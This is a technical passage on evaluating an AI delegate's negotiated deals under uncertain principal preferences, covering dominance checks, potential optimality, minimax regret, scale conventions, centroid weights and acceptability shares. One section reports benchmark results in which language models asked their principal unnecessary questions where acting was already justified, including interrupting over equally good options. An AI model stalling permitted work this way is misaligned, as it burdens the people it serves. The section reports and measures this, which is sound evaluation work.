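No single contract dominates C, but C is not the best contract under any admissible weighting. The average of A's and B's utilities is 70, 67.5 and 65 at the three corners, which beats C by 3, 3.5 and 3 points. Every admissible weighting is a mixture of the corners, so the average beats C by at least 3 points throughout the set. The better of A and B is at least as good as their average, so it also beats C by at least 3 points, but which one is better depends on the weighting.

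A deal is potentially optimal if it is best among the feasible deals under at least one admissible utility function. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, treats this as a separate question from dominance, derives a relationship between the two for additive utilities, and applies the analysis to a study of nuclear sites. To test a deal $x$, the evaluator looks for the weighting that treats it most kindly:

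$$\max_{w \in W,\; t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i\,(s_i(x) - s_i(y)) \ge t \;\; \text{for every other feasible deal } y.$$

The number $t$ is $x$'s lead over its closest rival, and $x$ is potentially optimal if the largest possible $t$ is at least zero. The largest $t$ is 23 for A, when only the fee counts, 18 for B, when all three issues count equally, and −3 for C. C comes closest to winning at weights of about 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, where A and B tie at 67.1 and C has 64.1.

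Testing for potential optimality takes one linear program per deal. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests running the test only on deals that survive the pairwise checks. Doing the pairwise checks first also prevents an error that can occur when weights can be zero. A deal with the same fee as A and worse terms on everything else would tie with A when only the fee counts, so it would pass the test even though A dominates it.

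If a deal fails the test, linear programming duality guarantees that some mixture of the other deals beats it at every admissible weighting. Any mixture of A and B with between 42.5% and 60% A beats C at all of them. Such a mixture is a short proof that the deal is never best, and anyone can verify it by checking the corners of the admissible set.

### Is signing C a fault?

Philosophers and statisticians have argued about options like C for decades, mostly in cases where probabilities are unknown. The same mathematics applies here because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, just as the illustrator's utility is linear in the weights.

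The philosopher Isaac Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, holds that a rational person chooses only options that are best under at least one permissible function. He calls these options E-admissible, and they correspond to the potentially optimal deals here. The economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley accept any option that no other option beats under every permissible function. Cailloux and Destercke trace this rule, called maximality, to Aumann's 1962 paper. Maximality allows C, which Levi's rule forbids.

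Levi objects that maximality ignores relevant information. In his example, one bet pays 55 dollars if a hypothesis is true and loses 45 if it is false, another bet does the reverse, and a third option is to decline both. Nothing is known about the hypothesis. Whatever its probability, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least 5 dollars, so declining is never best. If the bets instead pay 45 and lose 55, declining is best when the probability is near one half. Maximality compares options only in pairs, and in both versions no option beats another at every probability, so it treats the two versions alike.

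The same thing happens with the contracts. Adding 4 points to each of C's issue scores raises its utilities at the corners to 71, 68 and 66. No pairwise verdict changes, but C becomes the best contract at the weights 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. An evaluator who recorded only which contracts dominate which would miss this change. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) accordingly describes maximality as an approximation that keeps only pairwise preferences.

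Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives a rule of thumb for compromises between two parties who rank the other options in opposite orders. If both parties place the compromise closer to their worst option than to their best, no weighted average of their views makes it best, and Levi calls it "second worst". C is second worst in this sense. It lies 42.5% of the way up from B to A when only the fee counts, and 40% of the way up from A to B when all three issues count equally. The 4 extra points would put it more than halfway up in both cases.

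The main objection to Levi's rule is that it leaves too little room for caution. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) reports this criticism from Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who describe a choice in which the rule rejects the option that seems sensible. In a similar case from Troffaes, a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and one of six options pays 2.35 whichever side comes up. It is never the best option, but its worst expected payoff is higher than that of any other. C has the same appeal because it guarantees the illustrator a utility of 62, while A and B could each leave her with 50. C also has the smallest maximum regret of the five contracts.

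Walley's own defence relies on mixtures, which are lotteries over the options. If a person can also choose any such lottery, the two rules agree, because a lottery then dominates the compromise. In Troffaes's example, a lottery with a 20% chance of one option and an 80% chance of another has an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever side comes up, which beats the compromise's fixed 2.35. Levi replies that situations where every mixture is available are the exception. A delegate may be in such a situation if the publisher has kept both A and B open, since it could flip a coin and sign whichever contract came up, but it could not do this if A would have expired before B was offered.

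It also matters why the weighting is unknown. Suppose the illustrator has definite weights but hasn't stated them. Then A or B is better for her than C, but the delegate cannot tell which. A delegate that assigned probabilities to the weightings and maximised expected utility still would not choose C, because its average weighting would itself be admissible, and at that weighting A or B scores higher than C. The case for C therefore has to rest on avoiding bad outcomes, and the illustrator has not said how much she cares about that.

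An evaluator should probably record that C is never best, separately from the verdict on D. Caution could justify signing C but not D, because C was available and better than D under every admissible weighting.

### Three possible verdicts

A dominance check can support three verdicts on a signed deal:

- **Proven fault.** Another feasible deal dominates it. D and E are proven faults, and the evaluator can name a better contract in each case.
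- **Proven best deal.** It is at least as good as every other feasible deal under every admissible utility function. None of the five contracts qualifies.
- **No verdict.** Neither of the above holds. This is the result for A, B and C.

A further statement can change the last verdict to one of the others. If the illustrator really had turned down the contract scoring 80, 40 and 40 for the one scoring 60, 70 and 50, B would be the best contract at every corner of the smaller set, at least 4 points ahead of A. B would be a proven best deal, and A and C would be proven faults.

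A delegate that receives "no verdict" may still have chosen the worse deal. Signing A and signing B both receive it, although the illustrator's utility could differ by 40 points between them. The other two verdicts are only as reliable as the list of feasible deals. If the publisher would never have agreed to C, signing D was not a fault. Potential optimality also depends on which rivals are listed together. C is best at some weightings when A is its only rival and at others when B is its only rival, but at none when both are available. Levi accepts this consequence of his rule. An evaluator who mistakenly lists B as feasible could therefore conclude that C was never best when it might have been.

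### Acting without asking

When a deal is proven best, a delegate can also sign it without going back to its principal. *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a benchmark Li and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether language models apply this rule.

In one example, four people choose a flat, and the best flat is the one whose lowest ranking from any resident is highest. The model isn't told which of two flats one resident prefers. In one version of the task, the same flat wins whichever of the two that resident prefers, so the model should choose it. In the other version, the winner depends on that preference, so the model should ask. Other tasks leave the group's objective open, or set requirements that may be impossible to meet.

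Of the 4,320 tasks, half called for action and half for a question or a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6%. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where action was already justified, so it failed on 14% of those tasks and on less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for action. The accuracy figures for each type of task imply that only 49 of Astra's 303 errors involved a missing preference, while the rest involved open objectives or constraints.

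Accuracy also depended on the wording of the task. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt spelled out the required form of the answer, and to 97.6% when it also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each completion. The request for evidence may have helped because listing the best action under each completion is close to doing the dominance check.

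A model can also fail when several answers are good. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 another 480 tasks that listed the acceptable actions in every possible case, so that it only had to find an action common to all the lists. It got 451 right. In all 29 errors, more than one action appeared on every list, and the model asked about preferences instead of picking one. A delegate that did this would interrupt its principal to ask about two contracts that are equally good under every preference she might have.

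## Maximum regret as a score for a deal

Dominance checks give the same result for A, B and C, but B could leave the illustrator 40 points worse off than another contract would, and C at most 23. Maximum regret scores a deal by this possible loss. It is the largest amount by which the deal's utility could fall short of the best feasible deal's, over all admissible utility functions. A lower score is better, and zero means the deal is proven to be a best deal.

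### From one rival to the whole list

The pairwise maximum regret of a deal $x$ against a rival $y$ is the most by which $y$ could be better:

$$R(x,y) = \max_{w \in W} \; \sum_i w_i\,(s_i(y) - s_i(x)).$$

The maximum regret of $x$ is the largest of these numbers over $F$, the set of feasible deals:

$$MR(x) = \max_{y \in F} R(x,y) = \max_{w \in W} \Big[ \max_{y \in F} u_w(y) - u_w(x) \Big],$$

where $u_w$ is the utility function with weights $w$. The right-hand side gives the same number by another route. For each weighting, find the best feasible deal and measure how far $x$ falls short of it, then take the weighting where the shortfall is largest. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any feasible deal achieves, $\min_{x \in F} MR(x)$.

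The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea of maximum regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), for people who do not know the state of the world, such as whether it will rain. In *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (2001), Salo and Hämäläinen presented a method for people who have given only rough judgments about weights, and tried it on an old case study of international oil tanker negotiations. The method includes maximum regret, which they call the maximum loss of value. In a later survey, they explain that the measure is appealing because people can use it to decide whether the possible loss is small enough to stop answering questions.

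The definitions above follow *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006). In that paper, an imagined adversary sees which deal the system has chosen, then picks the user's utility function to make that choice look as bad as possible. "Regret" here means how much the user could lose because the system doesn't know her preferences, not how she feels afterwards.

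### Computing it

Each pairwise maximum regret comes from solving a linear program, and an evaluator who has checked for dominance has already solved it. The dominance check computes the smallest lead of $x$ over $y$, and $R(x,y)$ is the negative of that number. Scoring one contract takes one linear program per rival. The illustrator's list has five contracts, so scoring one takes four programs and scoring all five takes twenty.

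Again, we only need to check her three corners, because a weighted average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them. The table shows how far each contract falls short of the best one at each corner.

| Contract | Fee only (A is best, with 90) | Fee and schedule equally (B is best, with 75) | All three equally (B is best, with 80) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 23 | 11 | 18 | 23 |
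| D | 26 | 17 | 20 | 26 |
| A | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Minimax regret is 23, and C achieves it.

Listing every deal soon becomes impossible. A contract with ten terms and five options for each has 9,765,625 versions, which makes about 95 trillion pairs. Boutilier and colleagues avoid the list by using mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether a deal has a certain feature, so the program can search through combinations of features without writing them all out. The method, called constraint generation, goes like this:

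1. Start a short list of threats. Each threat is a rival deal together with a utility function.
2. Find the feasible deal whose largest loss against the listed threats is smallest. This loss is a lower bound on minimax regret, because more threats could only raise it.
3. Search all feasible deals and admissible functions for the threat that hurts this deal most. The loss it causes is the deal's true maximum regret, and therefore an upper bound on minimax regret.
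4. If the two bounds are equal, stop. Otherwise add the new threat to the list and return to step 2.

For the illustrator, suppose the list starts with contract A and the fee-only weighting. A has the smallest loss against that threat, zero. Step 3 finds that B beats A by 30 when all three issues count equally. With both threats on the list, C has the lowest maximum loss, 23, and the next search finds no larger loss, so C is the answer. The method reaches it without using C, D or E as a rival.

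Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on a house-buying problem with 20 attributes and 47,775,744 possible homes. It found the home with the least maximum regret in 0.48 seconds and needed only seven threats. A car-rental problem with 61,917,360,000 possible cars took 15 seconds and 63 threats. Running time grew exponentially with the size of randomly generated problems, but tightening the bounds on the utilities reduced it just as steeply.

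You can also stop early, since the two bounds show how far off the current answer could be. These times are for tests in which each utility parameter had its own upper and lower bound. They don't cover the illustrator's case, where the ranking links the weights to one another and calls for a somewhat harder program, which Boutilier and colleagues also describe.

### Safe but never best

C has the lowest maximum regret because it never scores far below the best contract, while A and B sometimes do. But C is never the best contract, since A or B always beats it by at least 3 points.

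This need not count against C. Salo and Hämäläinen's 2004 survey discusses a rule that recommends only potentially optimal options, and so excludes options that do reasonably well everywhere, and calls it a rather optimistic stance when information is incomplete. Whether C can be best also depends on the additive form, which the evaluator chose. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) gives an example with two criteria where weighted sums can select only two of the undominated solutions, although more interesting compromises lie between them. If the illustrator judged each contract by its weakest issue, C would be her favourite, because its lowest issue score is 58, against 52 for D, 50 for B and 30 for A and E.

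A delegate that can keep A and B open at the same time can also be cautious by choosing between them at random. If it signs A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7, its expected loss is at most 17.1 points under every admissible weighting, compared with a maximum of 23 for C. But the contract it signs will score either 30 or 40. An evaluator who looks only at that contract would rate this delegate below one that signed C, so it may be fairer to score a delegate that randomises on its lottery.

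The position of D is more awkward. D scores 26 and A scores 30, so D ranks above A, although D is a proven fault and A is undominated. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes respect for dominance as a point of consensus among decision theorists, who disagree about how to choose among the undominated options. Maximum regret does respect dominance when it compares a deal with the one that dominates it. If $x$ dominates $y$, then $u(x) \ge u(y)$ for every admissible $u$, and so

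$$\max_{z \in F} u(z) - u(x) \;\le\; \max_{z \in F} u(z) - u(y).$$

Since this holds for every admissible $u$, the largest value of the left-hand side cannot exceed that of the right-hand side. A deal therefore never has a higher maximum regret than one it dominates. C cannot score worse than D, but the proof doesn't apply to A and D because neither dominates the other.

The two scores can also be equal. A contract with 67 on the fee, 57 on the schedule and 62 on the rights would have utilities of 67, 62 and 62 at the three corners. C would dominate it, being 2 points better when the fee and schedule count equally and no worse at the other corners. Yet both contracts would score 23, because each has its largest regret when only the fee counts. A delegate that only minimised maximum regret could therefore sign either.

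The evaluator should therefore keep the dominance verdict next to the score. D has a lower maximum regret than A, 26 points against 30, but at least 2 of the points the illustrator loses under D are inexcusable because C was available, whereas there may be a good reason for signing A.

### Points need a common scale

Maximum regret compares the sizes of losses under different utility functions, so it depends on the convention that fixes each function's scale. When preferences are complete and there is only one function to consider, recommendations do not depend on its scale, as Punkka and Salo (2014) point out in *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*.

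The table compares three conventions for the illustrator. In the first, the weights add up to 1, as they have so far. In the second, the evaluator rescales each function so that the worst of the five contracts gets 0 and the best gets 1, like the scores in Microsoft Research's calendar task. In the third, the fee's weight is always 1, so every loss is measured in fee points.

| Contract | Weights add up to 1 | Each function runs from 0 to 1 | Fee's weight is 1 |
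|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.75 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 0.80 | 40 |
| C | 23 | 0.46 | 54 |
| D | 26 | 0.57 | 60 |
| E | 50 | 1.00 | 120 |

The first two conventions put the contracts in the same order, but the third makes B the best choice. When all three issues count equally, the fee has only a third of the weight, so a loss of 18 points becomes 54 fee points. B's largest loss occurs when only the fee counts, so it stays at 40. Measuring in fee points makes a loss look larger the less the illustrator cares about money, and this changes the ranking. The appeal of fee points is that they can be converted into dollars, which people understand.

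A different problem with the 0-to-1 convention is that its scores depend on the worst contract in the list. Suppose the evaluator removes E, which nobody should sign. D is then the worst remaining contract when the fee and schedule count equally, so its score rises from 0.57 to 1. A and B also rise to 1, because each is now the worst contract at some corner. With weights that add up to 1, removing E changes no other contract's score.

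A sensible reply is to fix the scale with two reference outcomes whose values are the same under every utility function. Boutilier and colleagues do this by using the same best and worst outcomes in all their questions. When the illustrator's weights add up to 1, a contract scoring 100 on every issue is worth 100 under every admissible function, and a contract scoring 0 on every issue is worth 0. If her utility function also describes her attitude to risk, then under every weighting a loss of 23 points is as bad as a drop of 23 percentage points in her chance of getting the 100-point contract instead of the 0-point one.

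The scores still depend on the reference outcomes, so the evaluator should set the ends of each issue's scale before seeing any deals. Otherwise, someone could set them to produce the winner they wanted.

### Removing a contract can reverse the order

If the publisher withdraws A, leaving B, C, D and E, B's maximum regret falls from 40 to 17 and C's from 23 to 18. B then scores better than C, although neither contract has changed and the illustrator has said nothing new.

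The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, if someone chooses C from a list, removing an option they did not choose should not make them switch to B.

One answer is that the reversal comes from not knowing the weights. With a single utility function, each deal's regret is the same number minus its utility, so removing a rival doesn't change the order of the others. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) goes further and treats violations of independence as the behaviour that reveals ambiguity.

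The objection is also weaker when regret is used as a score. Whether the delegate did well by signing B depends on which other deals it could have signed, and A is the deal the illustrator gives up if she cares mostly about the fee. Any score that compares a deal with the best available one depends on the list of available deals in this way.

Most changes to the list don't matter, either. At every weighting the best contract is A or B, so removing C, D or E would not change the other contracts' scores. An evaluator only has to make sure the list includes the potentially optimal deals. Adding a dominated deal cannot affect the scores of the others. Human shoppers, by contrast, are known to change their minds when a shop puts a clearly inferior product next to the one it wants to sell.

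Scores from different lists are harder to compare. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a regret bound for one feasible set does not generally carry over to another. A good estimate of the weights does carry over, but a small maximum regret doesn't show that anyone has one. If one outcome is best under nearly every weighting, its maximum regret can be tiny even when the weights are almost unknown.

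### Which deals were within reach

The list of feasible deals should contain those the delegate could have got from this particular counterparty. If the publisher is real rather than simulated, the evaluator may never find out whether it would have agreed to A. Adding deals to the list can raise a contract's maximum regret but never lower it, so the evaluator can calculate a range, using only the deals that were certainly available for the low end and all those that might have been for the high end. If only A is in doubt, B's score is between 17 and 40, and C's is between 18 and 23.

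Counting only the deals that came up during the negotiation would reward a delegate for not trying. A delegate that never asked for a high fee and signed B would score 17, even though its failure to ask may have lost the illustrator 40 points.

Dube studies a related problem with automated bidders in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026). A principal tells a proxy what an item is worth to them, and the proxy turns this report into a bid. Dube compares the proxy's bid after an honest report with two alternatives. Unrestricted regret is the principal's loss against the best possible bid. Within-range regret is the loss against the best bid the proxy would have made for any report, honest or not, so it equals the most the principal could gain by lying to the proxy.

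In 60,000 random games, within-range regret was lower than unrestricted regret 58% of the time, and it averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64. The difference was much larger when Dube had five language models bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and reduced their bids with a cap that the models did not know about. Average regret was 5.44 when measured against the bids that a different report could have produced, and 18.4 when measured against the bid that would have been best without the cap.

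Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Dube calls a proxy that always makes the same bid useless, yet its within-range regret is zero because no report could have produced a better bid.

Dube's range depends on what the proxy can be told to do, not on what a counterparty would accept, but delegates can have the same problem. Suppose a developer forbids the illustrator's delegate to ask for a fee score above 70. The delegate then cannot get contract A, although the publisher would have signed it. Given that rule, signing B has a maximum regret of 17 and was a reasonable choice. For the illustrator, who could have sent a different delegate, A still counts as an option and the maximum regret is 40. An evaluator who wants to know how well the product serves the illustrator needs the score that includes A, and one who wants to find out whether the model or the rule is at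 fault needs both scores.

Which deals the delegate could have reached also depends on how the publisher would have reacted to a different approach. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) deals with this by fixing each opponent's strategy, which is how it would act given its private preferences, and considering every set of preferences it might have. An evaluator could do something similar by running the delegate against simulated publishers that bargain in the same way but have different limits. The results would depend on how realistic the simulation is, since a real publisher might have walked away from a delegate that pushed for A.

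### Worst-case utility and ratios

Worst-case utility is a simpler cautious score that doesn't need a list of rivals. It is the lowest utility a deal has under any admissible function, which is 62 for C, 58 for D, 50 for both A and B, and 40 for E. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that people sometimes confuse choosing by this score with choosing by maximum regret, although the two agree only in special cases. Both favour C when all five contracts are available. If A is withdrawn, maximum regret favours B, but worst-case utility still favours C because the other contracts' worst-case scores don't depend on A.

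That stability has a drawback. If a publisher had offered only E, a delegate that signed it would have a worst-case utility of 40, the same as one that chose E over four better contracts. Maximum regret would be 0 for the first delegate and 50 for the second, because regret leaves out losses that nobody could have avoided. In an example from *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark that uses regret to decide which questions are worth asking, an agent has to choose a blend of ingredients without knowing some of the prices. A higher price for glucose syrup reduces the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret from not asking about it is zero.

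Worst-case utility can also give too much influence to one weighting. Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss the common objection that it considers only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a decision rule can ignore those states and still satisfy Milnor's classic axioms for worst-case utility. Minimax regret has a similar weakness. The problem does not arise at the illustrator's corners, where the contracts' utilities cover overlapping ranges, but it could if an evaluator scaled the utility functions carelessly.

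Another approach is to divide instead of subtracting. In voting theory, distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, when the voting rule's only input is each voter's ranking. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) traces the concept to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. According to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), the worst case always occurs at the extreme points of the set of utility functions that fit the rankings. At each point, a voter divides their utility equally among their top few candidates and gives the rest nothing, just as the illustrator's corners divide the weight equally among her top one, two or three issues.

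For the illustrator's contracts, the worst ratio of the best contract's utility to the signed contract's utility is 1.34 for C, 1.41 for D, 1.60 for A, 1.80 for B and 2.25 for E. Unlike maximum regret, these ratios don't require the utility functions to share a unit. Stretching some of the functions leaves the ratios unchanged, so C would still have the lowest if the evaluator switched to fee points. But the ratios change if the zero point moves. Suppose walking away without a contract is worth 40 points to her, and the evaluator counts only gains above that. The ratio becomes 1.85 for C, 4 for A, 5 for B and infinite for E, which gains her nothing when only the fee counts. Maximum regret stays the same, since subtracting 40 from every utility doesn't change the differences. Ratios therefore need a meaningful zero. An evaluator who knows what walking away is worth to the principal may reasonably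 report them, but nobody has asked the illustrator what it is worth to her.

### What a score of 23 guarantees

If the delegate signs C, no contract on the list is more than 23 points better for the illustrator under any weighting that agrees with what she has said. Boutilier and colleagues observe that her expected loss therefore cannot exceed 23 points either, whatever probabilities someone assigns to those weightings. They report that some clients who use automated procurement systems want this sort of guarantee because they don't want to miss a better deal, even when the chance of missing one is low. Knowing that the system does well on average does little to reassure these clients.

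As long as the list stays the same, the guarantee can only improve when she says more. For example, the imagined past choice that would make B a proven best deal would lower C's maximum regret to 18 and B's to 0. Boutilier and colleagues use such reductions to choose which question to ask next.

The score is the most she could have lost, which may be well above her actual loss. Her actual loss from C is between 3 and 23 points. It is 7.1 with the weighting 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 9.6 with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2. It reaches 23 only if she doesn't care at all about the schedule or the rights, which is hard to believe because she asked her delegate to negotiate both. If she confirmed that each of them carries at least 5% of the weight, C's score would fall to 18 and B's to 29.5, slightly better than A's 30. So the order of A and B depends on whether the evaluator allows extreme weightings.

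This is the usual complaint that minimax regret is too cautious, and that an evaluator might as well estimate how likely each weighting is. Boutilier and colleagues accept using probabilities when someone can supply them, but argue that good ones are often hard to get for a large group of users, while bounds are easier to obtain and maintain. That seems right for a delegate with many principals. With a single illustrator, asking whether she cares about her rights at all would probably help more than either probabilities or bounds.

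A lower score also doesn't mean that she would prefer the contract. C scores 23 and A scores 30, yet A is better for her by up to 23 points if she cares mostly about the fee. A delegate that signed A because it had good reason to think she does would score worse than one that signed C, despite knowing her preferences better. The guarantee also fails if the publisher would have signed a better contract that is missing from the list, if the evaluator misread one of her statements, or if none of the admissible functions describes what she wants.

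## Averages and shares over the set

C's maximum regret of 23 comes from a single weighting, the one where the illustrator cares only about the fee. To take all the admissible weightings into account, an evaluator can average a deal's utility over the set or measure how much of the set favours the deal. Both methods need a prior, a probability distribution over the admissible weightings.

### One weighting for the whole set

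The simplest method is to score every deal with one representative weighting. When the principal has only ranked the $n$ issues, the best-known choice is the rank-order centroid, which gives the issue in place $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \frac{1}{j}.$$

The centroid is the average of the corners of the admissible set. Corner $j$ divides the weight equally among the top $j$ issues, so issue $i$ gets $1/j$ when $j \ge i$ and nothing otherwise. The illustrator's centroid weights are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, which give B a score of 68.3, A 66.7, C 64.3, D 60.7 and E 41.7.

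Other formulas turn the same ranking into different weights. For three issues, rank-sum weights are proportional to 3, 2 and 1. The sum-reciprocal formula divides those numbers by 3, adds 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, and rescales the results. A fixed-ratio formula makes each weight 0.716 times the previous one.

| Formula | Fee, schedule, rights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 64.3 |
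| Sum-reciprocal | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | 61.3 | 72.2 | 63.6 |
| Rank-sum | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 |
| Fixed ratio | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 56.9 | 75.3 | 63.0 |

B wins every time, but its lead over A grows from under 2 points to more than 18, and A beats C only with centroid weights.

### Expected loss

A representative weighting looks like the single guessed function that the evaluator was trying to avoid. There is a better argument for it, though. The expected loss of a deal is its regret averaged over the prior instead of maximised:

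$$EL(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y \in F} u_w(y) - u_w(x)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y \in F} u_w(y)\Big] - u_{\bar w}(x),$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean weighting under the prior. The second step works because utility is linear in the weights. The first term on the right is the same for every deal, so the deal with the lowest expected loss is simply the best one at $\bar w$. If the prior is uniform over the illustrator's triangle, $\bar w$ is the centroid.

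The best contract's utility then averages 73.9, which gives expected losses of 5.5 for B, 7.2 for A, 9.5 for C, 13.2 for D and 32.2 for E. The minimax regret choice, C, has the third-lowest expected loss.

Probabilities also help with mistaken statements. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) describes Bayesian methods that make a weighting less likely when it conflicts with an answer, instead of excluding it. The illustrator's imagined past choice would make B a proven best deal, but only 40% of her triangle agrees with that choice. If she misreports such choices one time in ten, the weightings that disagree keep a combined probability of 14%, and A still has a 10% chance of being the best contract. Escamocher and colleagues avoid the Bayesian approach because it needs a prior and a lot of computation.

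### Shares of the set

In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) describe stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method that doesn't need weights from decision makers. For each option, it calculates which weights would make that option the preferred one and what share of all possible weights they represent.

The illustrator's shares are areas, so we can calculate them by hand. A's lead over B is 40 at the fee-only corner, −15 at the second corner and −30 at the third. It falls to zero 40/55 of the way from the fee-only corner to the second and 40/70 of the way to the third. A is therefore best in a smaller triangle with 8/11 × 4/7 = 32/77 of the area, or 42%. B is best in the remaining 45/77, or 58%, and C is not best anywhere.

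The method also gives the average weighting within each region, called the central weight vector. For A it is 0.752, 0.185 and 0.063, and for B it is 0.511, 0.344 and 0.145. *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Tervonen, 2007) explains that decision makers can use these vectors to learn which preferences lead to which option. An evaluator could show the illustrator both vectors and ask which is closer to her own preferences.

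First-place shares give both C and E a score of zero, although C never falls far behind. Salo and Hämäläinen raised this objection to the method. The 2001 extension, *SMAA-2*, concedes that the original can be "elitistic", favouring extreme options, and counts every rank, not just first place.

| Contract | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 14% | 21% | 23% | 0% |
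| B | 58% | 12% | 11% | 19% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Average ranks now show that C is a steady compromise. C's average rank is 2.26, the same as A's to two decimals, and B's is 1.90. Ranks still don't reflect the size of the gaps, so losing by one point counts as much as losing by thirty.

The other weakness is that similar deals divide the first-place share between them. Suppose the publisher would also accept a slight variation on B that scores 52 on the fee, 98 on the schedule and 88 on the rights. Its utility is never more than 2 points from B's, but the first-place shares become 40% for A, 35% for the new contract and 25% for B, so A now leads. The score of a delegate that signed B would fall by more than half because a nearly identical contract was available, while expected loss would hardly change.

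Shares do have one advantage over expected loss, in that they do not change when a utility function is rescaled, as long as the prior stays the same.

The choice between shares and averages may not matter much in practice. *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* (Vetschera, 2017) compared rankings built from shares with rankings from a single weighting and found small but significant differences in performance.

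### Drawing the sample

With more issues, nobody calculates these areas by hand. A computer draws many weightings from the set, ranks the deals under each and counts.

Drawing weights uniformly is easy when the principal has ranked all the issues. For three issues, two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.35 and 0.88, cut the interval into pieces of length 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12. Sorting the pieces to match her ranking gives 0.53 for the fee, 0.35 for the schedule and 0.12 for the rights. B beats A by 72.3 to 61.8 at these weights, so B gets one more first place.

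This trick doesn't work on sets produced by ratio bounds or comparisons of whole deals. *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* (Tervonen, van Valkenhoef and colleagues, 2013) uses a method that works for any combination of linear constraints. Hit-and-run starts at a point inside the set and chooses a random direction that keeps the sum of the weights at 1. It finds where the line through the point in that direction leaves the set on either side, moves to a random point between those two ends, and repeats.

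Successive points are close together, so the program has to discard most of them. Tervonen and colleagues found that keeping one point in every $(n-1)^3$ is enough for $n$ issues. That is one in 8 for three issues and one in 729 for ten.

The number of independent draws needed for a share to be within $\pm a$ of its true value, with 95% confidence, is at most

$$K = \frac{1.96^2}{4a^2}.$$

Estimating a share with a margin of error of one percentage point takes 9,604 draws, while 1,000 draws give a margin of about three points. As Tervonen notes, the number of issues doesn't change how many draws are needed, although it affects the computation each draw takes. With ten issues, hit-and-run would need about seven million steps to supply 9,604 usable draws. Estimating a central weight vector takes more draws than estimating a share, because only the draws where the deal comes first contribute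 to it.

### How often the centroid is right

Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, tested several rules on random problems with 5 to 15 issues and 5 to 50 options, generating 5,000 problems of each size. They drew the issue scores uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescaled the scores on each issue so that the best option got 1 and the worst got 0. They drew "true" weights uniformly from those consistent with a ranking of the issues. Each rule could use the exact scores but only the order of the weights. A rule got a hit if it picked the best option under the true weights.

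According to the summary in a companion paper, Sarabando and Dias's *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (2009), centroid weights did best among rules that included minimax regret and worst-case utility. Centroid weights had hit rates between 79% and 88% for problems of up to 15 options. Keeping the centroid's top two options instead of one retained the best option in 90% of cases.

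The companion paper included problems where the options' scores on each issue were also only ranked. When the rule treated the scores as equally spaced, hit rates fell to between 71% and 76%. With five issues and five options, the average loss was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.54. An evaluator who relies on averages has to accept that some principals will do much worse than average.

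Hit rates like these are a poor guide to a particular negotiation. If the prior is right, the chance of a hit on any one problem is the share of the set where the centroid's choice is best. For the illustrator, that choice is B, which is best on 58% of the set, so her contracts are much harder than the typical simulated problem.

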